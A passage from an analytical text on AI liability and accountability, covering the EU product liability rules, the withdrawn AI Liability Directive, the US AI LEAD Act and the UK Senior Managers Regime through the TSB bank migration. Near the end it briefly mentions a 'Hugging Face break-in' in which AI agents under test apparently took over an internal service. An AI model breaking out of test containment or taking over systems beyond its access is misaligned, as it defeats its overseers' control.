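A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it to use, also counts as a manufacturer. Product safety law, such as the AI Act, may define which changes are substantial. Where it sets no threshold, a change is substantial if it both alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee and creates or increases a hazard.

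The product liability test depends on danger rather than computing power, so someone who removes a model's safeguards might become its manufacturer under product liability law without becoming its provider under the European Commission's rough test.

Suppose the hospital in the melanoma case retrains the mole-sorting program on its own photographs without asking the company that sold it, and the program starts to miss cancers. If the change is substantial, the hospital counts as a manufacturer. It can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part its change did not affect, which would be difficult because retraining can alter how a whole model behaves. The seller can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it supplied the program. It would lose that defence if it had authorised the retraining.

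A manufacturer also keeps control of its software for as long as it can supply updates. It is liable for a faulty update and for failing to supply one needed for safety.

### Proving the defect

In the original melanoma case, a company in Canada trained the image model and a toolmaker in Germany adapted it. The program missed a German patient's cancer, causing €500,000 in damage from lost earnings, treatment costs, and pain and suffering.

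One missed cancer may not prove a defect, because nobody can expect such a program to be perfect. A pattern of missing far more cancers on dark skin would be stronger evidence, but the patient does not have the test results. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the toolmaker has to disclose relevant evidence. The court can protect trade secrets and require the toolmaker to present technical material in an understandable form.

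The toolmaker can disclose only what it has, however, and it may never have seen the Canadian developer's training data. The patient could sue the developer too and ask for the data directly. If neither company's files settle the matter, she can turn to the directive's presumptions. A court has to presume that a product is defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it owes;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
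- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

If the patient proves a defect, the court presumes that it caused any harm typical of such a defect. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if she shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. A company can rebut any of these presumptions. The safety-rule presumption will become more useful in August 2028, when the AI Act's duties for AI in regulated products are due to start. Postponing those duties has therefore also made lawsuits harder.

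The presumptions partly address Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages companies from testing. A company that never ran a test has no incriminating results to disclose, but it also has little evidence to rebut a presumption.

A manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed while the manufacturer controlled the product. This brings back a narrow version of the excuse of ignorance, because what the company itself knew does not matter. The defence would not help in the melanoma case, because a test on dark skin would have revealed the problem. It could matter much more when an AI agent behaves in a way that nobody could have predicted with existing tests.

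### Who pays first and who pays in the end

The patient would probably claim the whole €500,000 from the toolmaker, which is nearby. The toolmaker cannot reduce the claim by pointing out that the hospital stopped the nurses' second check, because a third party's conduct does not reduce a manufacturer's liability. It cannot rely on a disclaimer either, because no contract can limit what it owes the victim. Only fault on the patient's side can reduce the sum.

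Under joint and several liability, the patient can instead claim the full sum from the developer if the developer's model was defective and made the program defective. The developer has a defence if it proves that the fault lay in the program's design or in the toolmaker's instructions.

Once the toolmaker has paid, it can seek recourse under national law. Suppose a court attributes half the harm to the toolmaker, 30% to the developer and 20% to the hospital, and national law allows recourse against the hospital. The table shows how much of the loss each party finally bears, in thousands of euros.

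| Situation | Patient receives | Toolmaker bears | Developer bears | Hospital bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay | 500 | 250 | 150 | 100 |
| The toolmaker has validly waived recourse against the developer | 500 | 400 | 0 | 100 |
| The toolmaker has only 100 left, and the developer can pay | 500 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| The toolmaker has only 100 left, and the patient cannot reach the developer or anyone who stands in for it | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

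In the third situation, the developer pays the patient €400,000 and recovers €100,000 from the hospital. The developer is left paying €300,000, twice its share, because the toolmaker cannot reimburse it. Joint and several liability helps the victim most in this situation, since the other companies bear the risk that one company goes bankrupt.

If the toolmaker is nearly bankrupt and the developer is out of reach, the patient's best hope is a negligence claim against the hospital, which is not on the directive's list because it only deployed the tool. A representative of the developer in the EU would also help, and the AI Act requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint one. Unlike nuclear law, the directive does not require any of these companies to carry insurance. It lets governments set up schemes, preferably not funded by taxes, to compensate victims who find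 nobody able to pay.

The waiver in the second situation is common in software contracts. The directive expressly upholds it if the maker of the software component was a small business when it put the component on the market. For larger developers, the waiver's validity depends on national law. A developer with strong bargaining power might therefore use its contract to avoid reimbursing the toolmaker, much as BP's promise to Transocean overrode their shares of fault at Macondo. The toolmaker has good reason to choose a developer that is solvent and accepts recourse, but a small toolmaker may not find one.

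The victim has time to work out whom to sue, because the usual three-year limit starts only when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. But her right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

### Which countries were ready

Member states had to adopt the rules by 9 December 2026. By August, Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so, and twelve others had prepared drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The law firm found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. The German parliament passed its law on 8 October, so at least four countries met the deadline.

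On 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government still had not sent a bill to parliament. An Austrian patient cannot normally enforce a directive against a private company. But Austrian courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and she might have a claim against Austria for any loss the delay caused her.

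The national laws also differ, although the directive is meant to make them nearly identical. Finland's draft leaves out the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, an omission the directive allows. Reed Smith also reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals seem to make the presumption for technically difficult cases easier to obtain, which the directive may not allow. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) notes that the German and Slovak drafts omitted the special rule on waivers in favour of small software makers. The German government thought ordinary contract law made the rule unnecessary.

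### Losses that the directive leaves out

Only people can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data. Property used only for work does not count, and neither does data used for work. A person who suffers such damage can recover the resulting financial losses, such as the patient's lost earnings.

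The directive does not cover purely economic loss, meaning lost money without an injury or damage to property. The manufacturer whose parts the purchasing agent cancelled would get nothing for its idle factory, and it could not sue under the directive anyway because it is a company. A rejected job applicant would get nothing for discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with the position of JPMorgan's customers, who must bear any losses caused by the bank's AI agent. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent only loses their money.

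These are serious omissions, since many AI agents spend money, screen people or handle business data, and few can physically hurt anyone. One reason for caution is that a single software fault can cost thousands of businesses a day's trade, and strict liability for all of it could bankrupt a company over a small mistake. Victims can still sue under national laws on contracts, negligence and discrimination, but the directive's rules on evidence do not help them in those claims.

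### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for those lawsuits in September 2022. It would have made fault easier to prove under national law, without making anyone strictly liable. It would have covered claims against deployers as well as developers, for any loss that national law already recognised.

The proposal would have let a court order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing harm. If the company refused, the court would presume that it had broken its duty of care. The proposal would also have made it easier to link a company's carelessness to what an AI system did. A claimant would have to prove that the company broke a duty meant to prevent such harm, that the breach probably influenced the system's output, and that the output caused the damage. The court would then presume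 that the breach caused the output, unless the company rebutted this. For high-risk systems, a company could avoid the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link without it.

Suppose an employer gave a recruitment tool data that the tool's instructions prohibited, and the tool rejected an applicant. She could probably show that the employer had used the wrong data, but she could hardly prove that this had changed her score. The presumption would have spared her from having to prove that effect, though she would still have needed a national law that compensated her for the loss.

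In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the withdrawal to a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The best argument for the withdrawal was that the revised product liability rules already covered physical injuries and offered similar help with evidence.

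The dispute returned to the European Parliament in October 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, when Socialists and Greens asked for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swede who had led Parliament's work on the AI Omnibus, answered that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. This is a weak answer for victims, because the Act gives them no right to compensation.

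### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue the developer of an AI system on four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, and a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be strictly liable for such a defect. To win on careless design, a claimant would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. The bill would cover financial losses and damage to reputation as well as injuries.

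A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified the system in a way the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, or if it intentionally misused the system. Otherwise, the deployer could ask the court to remove it from the case, as long as the developer was a party, was within the court's reach and could pay. If the developer was bankrupt or out of reach, the court could hold the deployer liable in the developer's place, and the deployer would have a right to recover the money from the developer later.

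Under these rules, the wholesaler could leave the federal case if it used the model as the developer intended, even though it chose the purchasing agent's goal and gave the agent too much access. The developer would then have to defend itself alone. The manufacturer might still sue the wholesaler for negligence under state law, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict. If the developer were beyond the court's reach, the wholesaler would have to answer for the model's design as well, though it has only $200,000 in the bank. This rule would at least make businesses think about where their models come from.

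It is unclear whether the manufacturer could sue under the bill. The bill's definition of a claimant includes companies, but the section on who may sue mentions only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general. The rule for shared fault is also confusing. It makes a developer and a deployer "jointly and severally liable", but only for the portion of the harm that each one caused. If one of them went bankrupt, the victim would bear its share of the loss, which joint and several liability is meant to prevent.

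The bill is clearer about contracts. It would bar a developer from using its contract with a deployer to waive rights or unreasonably limit its liability for harm, and would bar both companies from doing so in their terms and conditions. Courts would not enforce such clauses. This goes further than the EU directive, which protects the victim's claim from disclaimers but leaves companies fairly free to decide by contract who ultimately pays.

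There are several objections to the bill:

- Its definition of an AI system covers almost any software that uses a computational method to help with decisions, perhaps including a spreadsheet.
- It would apply to every lawsuit filed after it became law, even over older harm, which no developer can now prevent by taking more care.
- A foreign developer could not deploy a system in the United States without appointing an agent there, and this would be hard to enforce for open models that anyone can copy.
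- States could still pass stronger laws, so developers would not get the single set of rules that many of them want.

Under the broad definition, a claimant would still have to prove carelessness, a broken promise or a dangerous defect, so the definition is less alarming than it looks. The lenient treatment of deployers seems a more serious weakness because, like full channelling, it would give them less reason to take care.

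The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and Congress has not passed it. Like the other pending bills, it will lapse when the current Congress ends. Durbin retires from the Senate that same day, so Hawley would need a new partner to reintroduce it with bipartisan support.

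## The TSB bank migration, 2018: a named executive answers for an outsourced system

Under product liability law, a victim can find a company to sue, but nobody has to say who inside the company should have prevented the harm. At BP, Uber and OpenAI, outsiders had to work that out afterwards, with mixed success. Since March 2016, British banks have had to name in advance the executives responsible for the main parts of their business, and regulators can fine those executives personally. In April 2023 a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, because he had not made sure a supplier was ready to run the bank's new computer system.

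### The Senior Managers Regime

Few bankers had to answer for the financial crisis of 2008. A parliamentary commission later found that senior people had claimed not to know what was going on, or had pointed to decisions that a committee took together. It called this an "accountability firewall of collective responsibility", a phrase that Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality* quotes. The Senior Managers Regime, which followed, has three main parts:

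- Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what that person answers for.
- The bank keeps a responsibilities map of who is in charge of what, so a regulator can look for tasks that nobody has.
- Each senior manager must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business follows the rules.

Two regulators enforce the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, focuses on whether banks are sound, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) focuses mainly on how they treat customers.

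A manager who took reasonable steps has not breached the duty even if the system fails, so the duty resembles negligence more than strict liability. Parliament first intended to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but it changed the law before the regime began, and regulators now have to prove that a manager did not. The regime applies Bovens's individual accountability, but much of the work of identifying who is responsible is done before anything goes wrong.

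### The bank, its supplier and 85 subcontractors

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and wanted to move it to a version of Sabadell's own platform by the end of 2017. Two Sabadell subsidiaries, together known as SABIS, were to build the British version, transfer the data and then run the system. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Abarca, SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors, and TSB had no contracts with them for this work. Abarca knew SABIS well because he had run its Spanish company until TSB hired him in October 2015.

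TSB did not formally assess at the outset whether SABIS could do the job in the time available. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2022) to the bank notes that SABIS had no experience of managing a large number of British subcontractors. When the work fell behind, TSB gave up its target of November 2017 and told the public that it would migrate in early 2018. It made that announcement almost a month before its board approved the new plan. The new plan soon slipped too, and TSB ran tests in parallel that it had planned to run in sequence.

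The platform ran two data centres at once so that one could carry on if the other failed. In early 2018 SABIS proposed testing only one of them under heavy use. TSB's IT department, which regarded this as a purely technical matter, agreed informally, kept no record of the decision and did not take it to the committee that should have made it. After the migration, errors in how the two centres worked together cut customers off from the app and the website. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) concludes that testing both centres would probably have found a problem of this kind, while the PRA said only that omitting the full test was a lost opportunity.

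### Two weeks of assurances

In April 2018 the board had to decide whether to go ahead. Once the data had moved, going back to Lloyds's systems would be practically impossible.

| Date in April 2018 | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | Three subcontractors that SABIS considered critical | Told SABIS that they were ready |
| 5 | SABIS | Wrote to Abarca that it felt "comfortable", although some tests were unfinished |
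| 10 | A fourth critical subcontractor | Told SABIS that it was ready |
| 10 | TSB's board | Gave Lloyds notice, and with it gave up the option of running a copy of Lloyds's platform |
| 17 | Abarca | Attested that SABIS was prepared and that he was satisfied with its confirmation |
| 18 | TSB's board | Considered a 972-page memo that recommended going ahead |
| 20–22 | TSB and SABIS | Carried out the migration |

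All but one of the assurances from SABIS and its subcontractors came with a list of unfinished work. The assurances were partly forecasts, and Abarca did not ask for an updated letter before he signed his attestation. SABIS's letter was in an online data room with the other evidence but not in the board's papers, and the board had a single paragraph from Abarca instead.

The data arrived intact, but many customers could not access their accounts. When the app and website failed, customers overloaded the phone lines and then queued in branches whose own systems were faulty. The migration disrupted all 550 branches and affected 1.9 million of TSB's 5.2 million customers. Over the following year the bank received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. It did not return to normal until 10 December 2018.

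In December 2022 the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million. Both figures include a 30% discount for settling.

### What made one person answerable

Almost everyone involved could blame someone else. SABIS built and tested the platform, and its subcontractors supplied much of it. TSB's other department heads each attested that their own department was ready, using the same wording as Abarca except for his extra paragraph on SABIS. TSB's risk and audit teams gave opinions, consultants wrote more than 40 reports, and the board approved the result.

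The many checks on whether SABIS was ready were much less independent than they looked. The board relied on Abarca, who relied on SABIS, which relied on its subcontractors. The risk and audit teams carried out many reviews, but some were narrow or out of date, and the PRA found no sign that anyone had discussed those limits with the board at the crucial moments.

The documents that the regime required resolved much of the uncertainty about who was responsible. Abarca's statement of responsibilities made him responsible for designing and managing the migration. The responsibilities map made him accountable for carrying it out, and the bank's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would cause instability. He shared the duty to follow the PRA's outsourcing rules with another senior manager, but their written division of duties made him responsible for the relationship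 with SABIS.

The PRA therefore did not have to trace each fault to one of 85 subcontractors before it could hold anyone to account. It examined how Abarca had carried out his own responsibilities and found three failings. He did not have SABIS reassessed after services that moved early, such as the mobile app and cash machines, ran into trouble. He did not obtain enough evidence that SABIS and its critical subcontractors were ready, or that SABIS had the subcontractors under control. And he relied on SABIS's letter without challenging it. The contracts met the PRA's rules, but this did not excuse him.

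The PRA based the fine on his income for the tax year before the breach ended, which was about £777,000. It set the fine at 15% of that income, or £116,600, and the settlement discount reduced it to £81,620. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

Was Abarca a scapegoat? He meets both of Thompson's criteria, since he knew that tests were outstanding and was free to ask for more. Unlike the safety driver in Tempe, he also had real influence over the whole project, and had already helped to postpone it once. But many others contributed, and the PRA criticised the bank partly because its board did not discuss the timetable or SABIS's readiness well enough. JD Supra's *Former chief executive of bank fined* counts three successful actions against senior managers for breaking the regime's conduct rules, and only the one against Abarca concerned TSB.

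The case also shows that naming one person can lead colleagues to leave the matter to him. TSB's directors and other executives relied on Abarca to vouch for SABIS, and the PRA warned banks against concentrating the expertise to manage a supplier in one person. Being named also didn't make Abarca careful enough, even though the regime came into force two years before the migration and so he knew throughout that he would have to answer for it.

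### Ten years of the regime

Penalties have been rare. The FCA opened 64 investigations under the regime in its first seven years and took one enforcement action, according to IFA Magazine's *Just one senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*. That action was against Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, for his own attempt to identify a whistleblower. Abarca's penalty was the first for breaching the rules that apply only to senior managers, according to Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action*.

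More recent figures from the FCA run from January 2022 to late 2024.

| FCA investigations into senior managers | Number |
|---|---|
| Opened in 2022 | 12 |
| Opened in 2023 | 11 |
| Opened in 2024, up to the FCA's reply | 1 |
| Closed since January 2022 | 32 |
| Closed with a fine or public censure | 2 |
| Closed with a ban from the industry | 0 |
| Closed without formal action | 28 |

In the other two closed cases, the FCA had dropped the allegations under the regime during the investigation. It opened seven more investigations into senior managers in the nine months to July 2025, three of them into chief executives. The law firm Ashurst suspected in *A View From The Exchange* (2025) that these people worked at smaller firms. Investigations of all kinds that the FCA closed in those nine months had lasted 62 months on average.

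These numbers do not show whether the regime works. A regulator should close a case if the manager took reasonable steps, and there could be few penalties either because the regime made everyone careful or because its standard was too vague to enforce. Jones reported for Reuters that the Bank of England had concluded the regime was working, although lawyers were surprised by how few sanctions there had been. Rundle (2021), in *The SMCR, five years on*, thought it debatable whether firms' cultures had improved but found that clearer responsibilities had given many managers a sobering incentive to avoid being caught out. That is plausible, but managers have reason to tell a reviewer that they behave better now. A stronger test would have compared banks, which joined in 2016, with the many firms that joined only in December 2019.

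Bankers feared that the regime would mean "heads on sticks", but it has led to so few penalties that the more common complaint has been about paperwork. The government consulted on reform in 2025, and HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarises 58 responses, many of them from financial firms and their trade associations. Firms objected to updating statements of responsibilities whenever a manager went on leave or a reporting line changed. They objected even more to certification, a related scheme that requires them to check every year that less senior staff in risky jobs are fit to do those jobs. Large firms made thousands of these assessments, and several respondents called the certificates a formality.

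The migration gives some support to the complaint about defensive paperwork. Abarca had asked SABIS for "comfort", and the letter he got was reassuring but contained little information. TSB's 972 pages did not lead anyone to ask the right question. But the statement of responsibilities, one of the shorter documents in the case, was also one of the most useful.

The government and regulators aim to halve the regime's overall burden. The first changes took effect in April 2026, and firms now have up to six months to report changes to statements of responsibilities, according to Chambers' *Financial Services Spotlight* (2026). That delay can matter in a failing project. In February 2018, about two months before the migration, TSB changed which executives attested to part of the testing, and apparently did not draw the board's attention to it. The Treasury also plans to repeal the detailed statutory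 provisions on the statements and let the regulators set their own requirements. Some respondents had warned that without rules in statute, firms might let responsibilities become unclear.

In October 2026 the regulators proposed ending certification for about 139,000 people and letting firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026), the FCA estimates that its proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year but admits that regulators would have less information and fewer preventive tools. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* fear unsuitable appointments. Managers appointed by notification would still have to take reasonable steps, so the proposals leave the part of the regime used against Abarca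 largely intact.

### Named people at AI companies

The nearest equivalent for AI developers is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Developers of models with systemic risk that sign its safety chapter commit to defining who is responsible for that risk at every level of the company, and to giving those people adequate resources. The Code distinguishes four tasks and suggests who might do each:

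- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages the risk.
- Executives who run activities such as research or product development own the risks those activities create.
- Another executive, who does not run those activities, supports and monitors the work.
- Internal or external auditors check whether it is adequate.

Separating the third task from the second is sensible, for the same reason that Thompson wanted to separate selling drilling leases from regulating safety. But TSB had much the same structure, with department heads, a risk team, auditors and a board, and it still went ahead with the migration. The Code also lacks the features of the British regime that made Abarca answerable. No regulator approves the executives, and the AI Office can fine the company but not its executives.

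California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how their internal governance ensures they follow their safety processes, but it does not require them to name an accountable officer. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to designate senior staff to ensure compliance and to have the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, sign a statement of compliance.

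A bill that Lord Holmes reintroduced in Britain's House of Lords in March 2025 would require every business that develops, deploys or uses AI to designate an AI officer, who must ensure that the business uses it safely and without bias. This would apply to a florist with a chatbot as well as a frontier developer. The officer would have to "ensure" safety, whereas a bank's managers need only take reasonable steps, so she could be held responsible for failures that nobody in her position could have prevented.

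A regime closer to the banks' would have been useful after the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI had been required to file a statement making one executive responsible for containing agents during tests, a regulator could have started with that executive instead of first finding out who had let the tests continue. It could have asked what she had done to make sure that warnings from on-call staff reached her, and whether two days was long enough to find out why agents had taken over an internal service. She might have a good defence if staff had hidden the warnings from her, but not if she had never set up a way to hear them.

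This would need a regulator with the power to demand such statements and punish individuals, which the United States does not have for frontier AI. A fine of about a tenth of a year's pay would hardly trouble an executive with millions in shares, so a ban from senior jobs might matter more. But a ban works only if other employers must respect it, and an AI executive could move to a country without such a regime. British firms already say that personal accountability puts off some candidates from abroad, particularly Americans.

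### Between one company's map and the next

The PRA could fine Abarca for supervising SABIS badly, but it could not fine the managers of SABIS or its subcontractors, because it did not regulate those companies. It reached SABIS only through the person at the bank whose job was to oversee it. A law could extend accountability beyond one company in the same way, by making a named executive at each deployer answer for checking the AI systems the company buys.

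Holding a named executive responsible works only to the extent that the executive can understand the system's risks. TSB belonged to the same group as its supplier, had detailed contracts with it and employed its former chief, and still did not understand the risks from the subcontractors. A hospital buying a program built on a large developer's model has none of these advantages. Its named executive might have no right to see the model's test results, and could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures she had little power to prevent. She could refuse to buy on such terms, which would put some pressure on suppliers if enough hospitals did the same, but a hospital that downloads an open model may have no supplier to pressure.

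Since January 2025, British regulators have also had powers over suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial system, which could include a large cloud company. They can demand information from such a supplier and test its resilience directly. This puts another company under supervision, but it does not make anyone responsible for how the companies' systems work together.

Even a well-run regime of this kind would fail in the earlier case of the hospital's connected risk score and ward monitor. The named executives at the two vendors and the hospital might each have taken every reasonable step within their own statement of responsibilities. The hospital could make its executive responsible for the connection between the systems, but he could do little about it unless the first vendor had to warn him before changing the score.
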